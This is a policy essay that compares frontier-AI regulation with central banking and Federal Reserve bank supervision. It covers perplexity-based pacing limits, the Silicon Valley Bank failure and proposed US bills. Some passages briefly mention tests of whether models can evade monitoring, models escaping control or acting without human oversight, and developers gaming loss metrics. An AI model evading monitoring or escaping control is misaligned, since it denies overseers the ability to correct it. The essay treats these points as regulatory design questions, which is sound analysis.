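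Economists later found the same link between more independent central banks and lower inflation in twelve countries moving from communism to market economies. Those banks were new, so old institutional habits can't explain the result, but the governments that most wanted stable prices may have written the strongest independence laws. Independence probably helps a country that already wants low inflation to achieve it, but the evidence gives much less reason to think that insulated officials can give a country a goal it lacks.

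### What may unelected officials decide?

The usual argument for an expert AI agency is that legislators don't understand AI. That is a reason to hire scientists, but not to make them hard to overrule. In The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, Tucker says he thinks this kind of argument isn't enough to justify independence, because experts could simply publish advice and leave elected politicians to decide.

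Tucker's objection to rule by experts is democratic. Voters can throw out a government that fails and keep their faith in the system, but they can't vote out a central banker, so an insulated agency that makes unpopular choices erodes trust in government itself. Tucker would therefore insulate an agency only if it passes several tests. Legislators must be able to state its goal in a form that outsiders can monitor. The public must have broadly settled preferences about that goal. There must be a real commitment problem. The agency must not make large choices about who gains and who loses, or about society's values.

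Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints his full list, which also requires policy tools that experts expect to work, a legislature able to oversee the agency, and a society that gives officials enough prestige to make them care about doing the job well. It then applies these tests to American agencies and finds that monetary policy does fairly well. The Securities and Exchange Commission, when it mainly enforced rules on honest disclosure, had no serious commitment problem and little need for independence like the Fed's. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau does badly because Americans disagree intensely about consumer protection and there is no settled way to judge the bureau's performance.

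An agency that fails the tests may still be worth having. Tucker calls it "sensible" to keep such decisions under political control. The FDA already operates under political control, since the president can dismiss its commissioner, and most of the proposed AI agencies could too.

### Would a government give way on AI?

A government that licenses AI models could easily come under pressure to break its own rules, like a government that vows not to build flood defences and then builds them once people have houses on the flood plain. Suppose it announces that it will block any model that fails a safety test. Two years later, an American company has spent billions of dollars on a model that fails. Customers are waiting, a foreign competitor is a few months behind, and the harm is uncertain and might not appear until after the next election. The president presses the agency to approve the model.

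If developers expect a refusal to be overturned, they will spend less on safeguards from the start, and the president will face the same choice with a more dangerous model. Developers who expect it to stand will do more of the safety work beforehand, so the agency will seldom have to refuse. As with inflation, much of the policy's value comes from what people expect before anyone applies it.

Events in 2026 give this some support. Hassett promised that AI models would have to be "proven safe", and a day later the White House chief of staff took the opposite position. The government was retreating from a proposal, not abandoning a rule under pressure from a particular company. But a developer deciding how much to spend on safety could not have relied on the announcement.

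The comparison with inflation is flawed in an important way, because releasing a risky AI model gets people the software, the medical research and the profits earlier. In Barro and Gordon's model, by contrast, a government that gives in to the temptation to inflate gains nothing, because everybody expects it. A president who overrules the agency might be giving in to temptation or might honestly judge that the benefit is worth the risk, and nobody can tell which from the decision alone. In the second case, the president has put a lower value on the harm H or a higher one on the benefit B in the approval rule from drug regulation, p > H/(H + B).

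Governments could err in either direction. Voters may want new models now, but after a disaster they might want everything stopped. Appointing a strict official, as Rogoff proposed for central banks, is a good remedy when a government is too lenient. It would make matters worse at an agency that already overweights harm, as critics say the FDA does. Strictness would also have a drawback like the one in Rogoff's model, since a very cautious official might hold back a model that network defenders urgently need during a wave of attacks.

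The commitment problem is separate from the race between companies, though people often confuse the two. OpenAI says that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). It wants shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind. More than 1,200 workers at the leading developers have asked Washington to help plan a slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Companies in this position need a rule that binds all of them. An ordinary government department can enforce such a rule, so insulating the regulator from politics helps only if the government itself might not stick to it.

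Insulating an AI agency from politics could help or hurt in a race between countries. It could make a promise to hold back more believable, which might reassure a foreign government that is racing out of fear but might equally encourage one that simply wants to win. An American agency has no power over either government.

So AI release decisions probably do involve a commitment problem. Tucker warns, however, that most of government does too. If that were enough to justify handing a subject to insulated officials, parliaments would have little left to do. A commitment problem can also fade. Larry Summers, co-author of the 1993 study, told Tucker in 2017 that central bank independence might no longer be justified in its current form, because the main danger had become too little inflation. The surge in inflation in 2021 and 2022 weakened his point about inflation, but the case for insulating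 officials still depends on how strong a temptation they are meant to resist.

### Does AI have anything like an inflation target?

The British government sets the Bank of England a target of 2 per cent inflation. A separate statistics office measures prices, and if inflation is more than one percentage point above or below the target, the governor must write a public letter explaining why. Members of the public can therefore easily check whether the Bank is meeting its target.

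The nearest thing to such a number for AI is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Given the beginning of a passage, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, or piece of a word. If it gave the N words that actually came next probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

If a model gave one correct word a probability of 1/2 and another 1/8, its perplexity on those two words would be 4, as if it had been choosing each time among four equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better. Researchers often use its logarithm, called the loss.

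In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using perplexity to compare developers and inform shared safety standards. He published OpenAI's own scores with the proposal on 22 November. Under his proposal, developers would agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specified milestone.

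Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the scores in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after February 2026. Perplexity itself therefore fell by roughly 2 per cent a year in the first period and about 14 per cent a year in the second. An official tracking the scores would have noticed the acceleration. But OpenAI took the test text from its own codebase, so its scores can't be directly compared with another developer's scores on different text.

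In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, built on the idea. They proposed evolving limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Developers would have to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman called perplexity the "closest approximation of model IQ".

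As Constantin points out, the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh on a first proposal, but the same criticism would largely apply to a central bank with no target figure, no statistics office and no duty to explain its decisions.

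Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but found three drawbacks in using loss as a limit.

First, perplexity leaves out much of what makes models capable. It measures how well a model has learned to predict text in pretraining, the first stage of training, which uses a vast amount of text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model practises tasks such as solving problems and writing code, and training reinforces what works. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives Kaplan's figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all have a loss of about 0.90, but they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower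 loss, about 0.876, but scores only 137. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, the more capable model.

The second drawback is that a developer can make a model's loss look worse without making the finished model weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model trained never to write the letter Z. The model would give zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity would be infinite, but it would still be extremely useful. An auditor would catch that trick but might miss a subtler one. Companies also have honest reasons to change how they train, so it isn't always clear what should count as a trick.

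Kaplan also expects that limiting only pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under such a limit, using models whose developers publish the weights. At a constant perplexity, their capability scores still rose 52 per cent as fast as the scores of the best open models, with a confidence interval of 35 to 75 per cent. On that estimate, a cap would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure that the result carries over to the leading closed models, and companies facing a cap would have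 more reason to look for ways around it than the companies in the data did.

Perplexity can still be useful. Kaplan thinks it is a far better measure of capability than the amount of computing used in training. Larsen and colleagues would support even a simple cap if a reasonable third party judged compliance, but they worry that companies would keep discovering better training methods and then advance suddenly when the cap was lifted.

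Perplexity resembles the money-supply targets that several central banks used in the 1970s and 1980s to control inflation. Growth in the money supply had moved with prices in the past, but the relationship became unreliable and the banks gave the targets up. Charles Goodhart, a British economist who advised the Bank of England, had observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once officials use them for control. Central banks could target inflation directly instead, since that was what they wanted to control. Perplexity is a stand-in for capability, which is itself a stand-in for harm, and no AI regulator has a direct measure of harm to use instead.

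Kaplan would add a general capability score after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants outside auditors working inside the companies. These measures would describe a model much better than perplexity alone, but they are further from Tucker's idea of a goal. Tucker wants legislators to rank an agency's objectives, because otherwise officials will do it. If a new model is more capable than the last one but easier to monitor, somebody has to decide whether that is an improvement.

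If a legislature set an AI agency a direct target for harm, such as keeping the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe below one in a thousand each year, nobody could check whether the agency was meeting it. Ten years without a catastrophe would be 99 per cent likely if the agency was meeting the target, and still 60 per cent likely if the true risk was one in twenty a year, fifty times too high. Officials who try to prevent banking crises have a similar difficulty, and they also keep much of what they know about individual banks secret. Tucker calls bank supervision a "trust us" regime and thinks it inconsistent with democratic values as it stands. An AI regulator that relied on confidential tests would resemble a central bank's supervisors far more than the officials who set interest rates.

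### Contested values

Tucker thinks the public's aims are broadly settled for financial stability but not for environmental policy. AI involves both settled and disputed aims. Hardly anybody wants a model on sale that can guide a novice through making a pathogen. But Senator Sanders wants to ban superintelligence permanently, while the White House wants to avoid burdening the companies trying to build it, and officials can't determine which of them is right by testing. Altman and Brockman themselves say that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence.

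If Congress handed that dispute to an insulated agency, the dispute would continue there. The American Interest's *Unelected Power* (2018), a review of Tucker's book, makes this point about one agency and adds that handing power to it damages the legitimacy of Congress's better-justified delegations. If an AI commission had to decide whether superintelligence was desirable, people would probably fight over that question at every appointment.

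The test about gains and losses is also hard to pass. Holding back one company's model for six months may let a competitor take its market. A decision on whether companies may publish their weights affects thousands of smaller firms that build on them. Tucker's full test also rules out choices that materially shift political power, which some people think advanced AI will do more than any previous technology. Central banks don't pass perfectly either, since cutting interest rates helps borrowers and hurts savers. But those effects are mostly by-products of pursuing an agreed goal, whereas an AI regulator would often have to choose who gains before it could say what its goal was.

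A good reply to the democratic objection is that elected politicians aren't making these decisions now. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, acknowledges on OpenAI's behalf that the leading laboratories largely set their own rules for managing these risks. Even a heavily insulated commission would be more accountable to the public than a company's executives, since it would at least be bound by a statute and face hearings in Congress. But this reply supports public regulation in general. A department whose head answers to the president would also take these decisions out of companies' hands, and voters could hold the president responsible for them.

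Tucker's tests do allow a narrower kind of independence. Central banks typically choose how to pursue a goal set by others. Congress could similarly list specific dangers, such as substantial help with making biological weapons, and set the level of risk it will accept. Professional staff would then judge whether a model exceeds that level, without instructions from the White House. On wider questions, such as how fast AI should advance, they would publish evidence and leave the decision to politicians.

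The president could keep the power to overrule a refusal to approve a model. Tucker accepts such overrides if the statute explicitly provides for them and politicians must use them openly. A president could then still release a risky model to win a race, but would have to sign a public order that goes against the written findings of the government's testers. Central bankers have stronger protection, but this would still make it harder for a president to give in to the pressure to release. It also wouldn't require Congress to stop the president from dismissing officials, and the Supreme Court's 2026 ruling has made it doubtful that Congress can.

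## What would bank-style supervision of AI developers involve?

The Federal Reserve's bank supervisors try to keep banks from failing by watching each one closely and telling it to correct its faults. They do this without anything like an inflation target, and an agency could supervise AI companies in much the same way.

### Inside a large bank

The Federal Reserve watches the largest banks most closely. Each US bank with at least $100 billion in assets has a dedicated team from one of the Fed's twelve regional Reserve Banks. The Fed says the team regularly meets the bank's managers, reads their internal risk reports and talks to other regulators. The team also examines particular subjects in depth, such as the bank's internal audit. In a "horizontal" examination, supervisors examine the same subject in the same way at several banks, so a bank with unusually poor practices stands out.

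Examiners rate a bank from 1 (strong) to 5 (critically deficient) on its capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity (its ability to pay out cash when customers ask for it) and exposure to market prices. The bank learns its ratings but has to keep them confidential. When examiners find a fault, they record it as a "matter requiring attention" or, if it is urgent, a "matter requiring immediate attention". If the bank doesn't fix the fault, examiners can negotiate a written agreement with it. After that they can issue public orders, impose fines and remove managers.

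Banks must also hold capital, which is the part of their funding that they don't have to repay. Suppose a bank has made $100 of loans with $92 from depositors and $8 of capital. It can lose up to $8 and still repay every depositor. Since 1991, federal law has given regulators more power over a bank as its capital shrinks. A bank that falls below the minimum must limit its growth and produce a plan for raising more capital. If its capital falls to 2 per cent of its assets, regulators generally have 90 days to take it over. Congress made many of these steps compulsory because regulators in the 1980s had let insolvent savings institutions go on lending, a commitment problem of the kind Kydland and Prescott described.

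A drug reviewer judges one product for one use, mostly at one time. Bank-style supervision suits a business that changes from week to week, and it covers activities that never lead to a product. But a bank carries on as before while its supervisor hesitates, whereas a drug company hurries to answer the FDA's questions because its drug stays off the market until the agency approves it.

### Stress tests before and after the crash

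A bank's capital shows how much it could lose today and still cover its debts. A stress test estimates how much capital would remain after a hypothetical disaster, such as a recession. If a bank starts with $10 billion of capital, loses $7 billion in the recession and earns $2 billion, it ends with $5 billion. If supervisors want it to end with at least $6 billion, it has to raise another $1 billion now.

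The best-known test took place in early 2009, when investors couldn't tell which big American banks were close to insolvency. Regulators examined the 19 largest at the same time, which Ben Bernanke, then the Fed's chairman, called unprecedented in *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009). The harsher of two scenarios had the economy shrinking by 3.3 per cent in 2009, house prices falling by 22 per cent that year, and unemployment averaging 10.3 per cent in 2010. This scenario wasn't extreme, since actual unemployment in 2009 was slightly higher than in the scenario.

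Regulators published the results on 7 May. According to newspaper headlines collected by beSpacific, the banks could lose up to $599 billion, and ten of them were short of capital by a total of $75 billion. Each of the ten had until 8 June to plan how to raise the money and until 9 November to raise it, according to Auto Remarketing's *Fed Banking Supervisors Offer Update on Capital Assessment* (2009). That November the Federal Reserve (2009) said that the ten banks had added more than $77 billion of common equity and that publishing the results had helped to raise public confidence.

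The Fed was judging its own work, but the claim is plausible. Investors learned how much capital the banks lacked, and they knew that the Treasury would supply it to banks that couldn't raise it privately. An AI agency that published a failed test without a remedy and a deadline would probably frighten people more than it reassured them.

Regulators had run stress tests before the crisis too. Carpenter and Ezell point out that those tests didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices, citing a 2015 paper by the economists Frame, Gerardi and Willen. That paper is about Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two giant mortgage companies that repeatedly passed their regulator's test before the government had to take them over in September 2008. The regulator also kept using a model of mortgage defaults fitted to old data while lenders were making riskier loans.

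Carpenter and Ezell see the same weakness in red-teaming, because testers tend to study dangers that somebody has already imagined. Stress tests are still attractive for AI because they don't require p, the probability that a product is safe. The approval rule from drug regulation does, and nobody can estimate p well for a frontier model. In a stress test, the supervisor assumes that something has gone wrong, for example that thieves have copied the model or that a filter against biological questions has stopped working. The company then has to show how soon it would notice and what it could still do. Somebody must decide how bad a disaster to assume, but that is easier than estimating the odds of every possible one.

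### Thirty-one open faults

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies and their investors, tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. It put much of its depositors' money into long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 8 March 2023 it announced a loss of $1.8 billion on securities it had sold. Most of its deposits were above the $250,000 limit on federal insurance, and customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day. Regulators closed the bank on 10 March.

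Supervisors had already found many problems at Silicon Valley Bank. The *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's 2023 review reports that 31 findings were still open when the bank failed, about three times as many as at similar banks. Twelve of the 31 were matters requiring immediate attention, and five of those had been open for more than a year, according to the review's full list.

The ratings barely reflected this. From 2017 to 2021 examiners rated the bank's management satisfactory and its liquidity strong. A new team took over in 2021, after the bank had passed $100 billion in assets, and issued six findings about liquidity that November. The team considered rating the bank's governance deficient, but it and other Fed officials decided they didn't yet have the evidence, because the previous team had rated the bank satisfactory only a few months before. The downgrade came in August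 2022. It should normally have led to a written agreement to fix the problems, but officials had spent more than seven months drafting one and still hadn't finished when the bank failed.

Meanwhile, the bank repeatedly failed its internal liquidity stress tests from July 2022, and managers responded partly by making the tests' assumptions less cautious. Supervisors accepted the bank's description of the shortfall as "operational". The Fed later judged that the shortfall broke a regulation and that supervisors should have demanded immediate action.

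The powers that grow as capital shrinks depend on how capital is measured, and they were no help here because Silicon Valley Bank's reported capital looked healthy. Under its rules, the bank didn't have to subtract losses on securities it hadn't sold. According to Times of Oman's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure* (2026), a later review found that those losses exceeded the bank's capital.

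### Why didn't the supervisors act?

The 2023 review blamed Silicon Valley Bank's managers first, but it also blamed a change of policy at the Fed. Congress loosened the rules for mid-sized banks in 2018, and the Fed then raised the threshold for closer supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion in assets. This delayed closer supervision of Silicon Valley Bank by at least three years. Fed staff told the reviewers they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more proof before criticising one. The hours they had scheduled for supervising the bank fell by more than 40 per cent between 2017 and 2020.

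Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, has since commissioned another review from Starling, a consulting firm. The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* explains that staff had done the earlier review quickly and with a limited scope. Starling released its first findings in September 2026. Once (2026), in *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act*, reports that supervisors knew or should have known about the bank's weaknesses by March 2022, but examiners thought it personally safer to do nothing than to risk being wrong. Starling rejected the 2018 law as a cause of the delays.

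Its second set of findings emphasises instead that staff had taken substantial action, which didn't work because the Fed's board in Washington and the regional Reserve Banks shared the authority, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure* (2026). This fits better with the dated list of findings. Supervisors had issued 54 findings to the bank from 2019 onwards, but nobody made it repair the most serious faults in time.

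Starling's verdict on the 2018 law calls for caution. According to a letter released by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), the firm appears to have close ties to Randal Quarles, who led the loosening as President Trump's first vice chair for supervision. The Fed also hasn't published the full report, so outsiders can't check it. The higher threshold clearly delayed closer supervision, but it is a weaker explanation for 2022, when the faults went unrepaired even though the bank had a larger team and stricter standards. The two reviews largely agree on this narrower point, which matters most for AI because the supervisors had all the access they needed.

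### The same tools at an AI developer

Most of the supervisors' tools have a fairly natural equivalent.

| At a bank | At an AI developer |
|---|---|
| Dedicated team of examiners | Resident evaluators who can test models, read logs and question staff |
| Quarterly returns | A quarterly list of models and test results, with serious incidents reported within days |
| Examination of controls | Checks on who can copy a model's weights, and whether anyone would notice |
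| Reading of internal risk reports | Inspection of models used only inside the company |
| Findings, agreements and orders | Findings with deadlines, then limits on growth, suspension of a model and loss of a licence |
| Capital | No close equivalent |

Resident evaluators, which the proposed SAFE AI Act also includes, would be most useful for what a review before release can't cover. One example is internal deployment, a developer's use of a model inside the company before or without public release. A company could use a model to write its software and run its experiments for months before applying to sell the model. A resident evaluator could ask what the model is allowed to do without a person's approval and how much of its activity anyone checks.

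Supervision could also cover the security of the weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model. Someone who steals them has the whole model and can remove its safeguards, and no regulator can recall the copy. Evaluators could count the people and automated accounts with access to the weights, and commission a mock theft to test the alarms.

Evaluators who spend years at one company may come to share its views. Horizontal examinations would help, because colleagues who had just seen a rival's security would notice if this company's was worse. Evaluators would also need records to examine. Carpenter and Ezell warn that AI developers' documentation is inconsistent and that some internal testing may have left no detailed record. Banks have large compliance departments partly because regulators kept asking for information. An AI agency would probably spend its first year or two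 getting companies to keep better records.

Capital is the hardest of the bank supervisor's tools to replace for AI. It absorbs losses whatever their cause, so supervisors don't have to predict what will go wrong. AI safeguards are much more specific. For example, a filter that blocks questions about pathogens doesn't stop someone from stealing the model. The agency could require insurance or a cash reserve, but that would mostly pay for damage afterwards, and no plausible sum would cover the worst cases. The agency therefore couldn't tie its powers to one figure, as bank regulators do with capital.

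A supervisor could tie stronger orders to overdue repairs. For example, an urgent finding could lead automatically to a stronger order after 90 days, unless a named official gave written reasons for an extension. Silicon Valley Bank received two urgent findings about liquidity on 2 November 2021. Without an extension, this rule would have led to a stronger order at the end of January 2022, more than a year before the bank failed. The rule doesn't require supervisors to measure harm. It does require an official to sign off on any delay, which should matter to examiners who think it safer to do nothing.

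It would have drawbacks. Some repairs take longer than 90 days, and examiners who dislike confrontation might stop calling problems urgent. In 2020 and 2021 the Fed's staff noticed faults in how the bank managed interest-rate risk, but passed them on only as advice or spoken remarks. Senior officials would have to read that kind of feedback as well. Since the Starling findings, the Fed has required its examination teams to send a monthly report on any matter where they were unsure whether to act.

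The agency's orders should become stricter in steps, because an agency that could only shut a company down would seldom dare to do it, and the company would know that. After a missed deadline, the agency might forbid the developer to start a larger training run or to give its models new permissions, much as regulators stop a weak bank from growing. It might then suspend one model, including its use by the company's own staff, and only after that withdraw the licence.

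Timing would be harder than in banking. The Fed assembled its larger team for Silicon Valley Bank only after the bank had crossed the $100 billion threshold, and the bank's first official stress test wasn't due until 2024. Staff avoided applying the stricter standards early because senior officials had discouraged it. An AI developer could pass a capability threshold between two quarterly visits, so the agency would need the team and the tests ready beforehand.

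### An ordinary quarter

An examiner responsible for one frontier developer would visit it repeatedly, even when nothing had obviously gone wrong. Before each visit, the company would send a list of every large model it was training or using, including those it had no plans to release. The list would show the computing power used so far for each model, its latest capability scores, who could use it and what it could do without a person's approval. The examiner would also want the results of every safety test since the last visit, including tests the company had repeated or abandoned.

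The examiner would next ask for any changes the company had made to the tests themselves. If a model exceeded a limit in May and the company raised the limit in June, the examiner would ask who approved the change and why. Silicon Valley Bank made a comparable change in 2022, when it was in breach of its interest-rate risk limits and altered the assumptions in its risk model, which made the measured risk smaller.

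Part of an examiner's job would be to check the company's returns against its raw records. If the company had wrongly left out one incident in twenty, a random sample of 60 incidents from its internal logs would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one omitted incident. The examiner could do the same with records of access to the weights, looking for people who had changed jobs but could still copy a model.

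The examiner would also ask the developer to demonstrate its emergency procedures. Silicon Valley Bank had the right to borrow from the Fed in an emergency, but it didn't test its ability to do so in 2022 and didn't have the arrangements in place when the run began. A developer may similarly have a written plan for withdrawing a dangerous model but never have tried it. The examiner could pick a model, ask staff to cut off its access to the company's systems that afternoon, and measure how long they take.

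Finally, the examiner would go through the list of old findings with the managers responsible, check for evidence that each problem had been fixed, and either close the finding or start the next step. Directors should see the list too. At Silicon Valley Bank, the board often treated supervisors' findings as a compliance exercise.

### How many examiners would it take?

Carpenter and Ezell report that there were more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. The existing AI institutes have far fewer staff. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had more than 100 technical staff in 2025. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that tests AI models, was smaller, with probably a few dozen people.

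The comparison exaggerates the gap. The figure of 60,000 examiners comes from labour statistics that also count people at private firms, so the number in government is probably a good deal lower. Those examiners also cover thousands of banks, whereas only a handful of companies build frontier models.

The Fed's team for Silicon Valley Bank is a better guide to staffing. It had about eight people while the bank counted as a regional bank. In 2021 the Fed approved a team of 20, of whom 15 were in place at the end of 2022. Twenty evaluators at each of five AI developers would come to 100, roughly the size of the British institute's technical staff. The agency would need more people for horizontal examinations, security and enforcement, but it might need only a few hundred in total. It would have to hire people away from companies that pay far more.

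Keeping supervisors could be harder than hiring them. From 2016 to 2022, the assets of American banks grew by 37 per cent, while the number of supervisors in the Federal Reserve System fell by 3 per cent. Bowman has since cut the Fed's supervision division by about 30 per cent. *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision* (Berry, 2026) reports that she is also reorganising the work into five regions, each with one leader, which might fix the divided authority that Starling described. The same plan would raise the size at which banks face tougher standards.

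## Which agencies have been proposed, and what could each do?

In the first week of December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI, and each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies, much as the Federal Reserve assigns a team to each large bank. The MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act would leave testing to independent verification organisations, which are private bodies that the government approves to check whether developers meet a standard. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, point out that all three would let the government block a dangerous model, and that none would override stronger state laws.

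None of the three proposals is close to becoming law. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released SAFE as a discussion draft on 2 December, and Senator Adam Schiff introduced MONITOR the next day, according to press releases carried by Targeted News Service. Representative Lori Trahan revised FRONTIER in November. Jay Obernolte, the Republican lead sponsor of the July version, has not formally joined the new one. Maloy is therefore the only Republican behind any of the three. This Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will have to start again in the next.

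The table compares the three with two other bills, one that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 and a draft that Anthropic circulated in autumn 2026.

| | Who tests | Who decides what is safe enough | How officials could stop a release | Department |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | Government evaluators inside the company | Government, through binding standards | Commerce Secretary blocks it | Commerce |
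| MONITOR | Independent verification organisations | The regulator that grants approval | No release without approval | Commerce |
| FRONTIER | Independent verification organisations | Verifiers, using methods the regulator has accepted | Emergency order | Commerce |
| Hawley-Blumenthal | Government, with some outside testers | Government | No release until the model meets the criteria | Energy |
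| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators who register with the government | The bill lists the risks that count | Order, only for an imminent large-scale risk | Commerce |

### Which companies would be covered?

A regulator needs a way to identify frontier models before anyone has tested them, and bills usually rely on the amount of computing used in training. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same figure as in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer couldn't stay under the threshold by shifting computing from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Kaplan fears companies would make that shift under a limit on perplexity.

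FRONTIER would place more duties on developers with higher revenue and AI spending. Every developer of a frontier model would have to report serious safety incidents, and publish a report on the model's abilities and risks when releasing it. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to publish a safety plan, follow it and hire an auditor every year to check that it does. Only a "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, would need an independent verification organisation.

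The rules leave a gap because a developer has to meet both the revenue test and the spending test. Suppose a company raises $20 billion from investors, spends it all on training, and keeps the resulting model for its own research. With no revenue, it wouldn't even count as "large". It would have to report incidents but could skip the safety plan, audit and verification, even if it had the most capable model in the world. Dropping the revenue test would close the gap and still exempt small firms, because they don't spend a billion dollars on AI.

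The July text also lets officials raise the thresholds but not lower them. This protects small companies from a regulator that keeps expanding, but it leaves officials unable to respond as training methods improve. If better methods halved the computing needed each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take a quarter of that in two years, and the law would no longer cover a newcomer that built one.

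### Who would test the models?

Under SAFE, government evaluators would test a model before the company released it and before the company used it internally. Government staff can use classified knowledge about weapons and hacking, and they don't need the developer's repeat business.

The main argument for private testers is that nobody yet knows how to test AI models properly. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, argues that this is why Congress shouldn't simply fund CAISI, the Commerce Department's existing testing body. Testers can learn a lot by attacking a model, it says, but they can't tell when they have tested enough to call it safe. The best independent work comes from a few small groups, such as METR and Apollo Research, which depend on whatever access they can negotiate. Licensing them would turn this work into an industry and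 attract money and talent.

The Institute for Security and Technology raises the same problem in its critique of OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for federal rules. The blueprint includes evaluations for severe risks, third-party audits, transparency reports that outsiders can compare, and a "procurement gate" that would tie government contracts to compliance. The institute objects that these measures depend on methods that don't exist yet, so somebody has to develop the methods before the measures can be carried out.

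That objection applies to private testers as much as to public ones, because a licence doesn't help a company measure something that nobody can measure. Several competing testers might well find good methods sooner than a single office would, but developers might gradually move to the most lenient one.

FRONTIER's July text addresses that danger fairly carefully. An organisation that wants a licence must submit a plan describing its tests, how it would require a developer to fix faults, and how it would keep up with new technology. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, must find that the organisation is independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan is adequate. Panels of outside experts can advise on this. The organisation loses its licence if a model it verified turns out to be too dangerous, unless it had reported the fault and recommended an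 adequate repair that the developer failed to make.

A verifier would therefore have good reason to record every weakness it found. The threat of losing its licence is less convincing if there are only three or four verifiers, because officials would hesitate to revoke a licence if that left several developers with nobody to check them. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the bill also requires the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to review each year whether the verifiers are still independent of the developers.

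Private testing doesn't remove the need for public expertise either. To judge whether a verifier's plan is adequate, the Under Secretary's staff must understand the tests about as well as the verifier does. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* lists the office's other duties under the July text, including writing the rules, reviewing incident and risk reports, collecting fees and advising the Commerce Secretary on emergency orders. It argues that the bill does very little to set up this office.

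### How safe is safe enough?

SAFE would require models to meet government standards. FRONTIER has no binding federal safety standard. Under FRONTIER, Commerce would specify what a company's safety plan must cover, such as cybersecurity and incident response, but the company would choose its own risk thresholds.

Under the July text, the verifiers would accept precautions against catastrophe if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. The FDA weighs a drug's benefits against its side effects in a similar way. A catastrophe means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, committing a crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

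Suppose a model would bring $20 billion of benefits and might cause a $500 billion disaster. If the chance of the disaster is 1 per cent, the expected harm is $5 billion and the model passes, but at 5 per cent it is $25 billion and the model fails. No existing test is precise enough to distinguish those two probabilities. The rule also permits very large risks from valuable models. A model that brought $100 billion of benefits could have almost a one-in-five chance of causing the same disaster and still pass. The developer and its customers would enjoy most of the benefits, while the victims might be people who never used the model.

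A government standard could rule this out by setting a maximum risk that no benefit can excuse. In a coalition letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) asked for government-set standards as a minimum. Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the conservative Institute for Family Studies also signed. The signatories also want independent tests before a company uses a model internally, which SAFE would require.

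SAFE differs most from the other proposals because it would regulate the pace of development. CAISI could require a company to "specify ... and adhere to bounds" on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on the resources used to develop them. It could also require a given level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues read as a power to ban fully automated AI research. SAFE would give a legal basis to the kind of limits that Altman and Brockman proposed two days before the draft came out, although CAISI would still need a better metric than perplexity.

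The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. That would give companies a reason to look for dangers the official tests missed.

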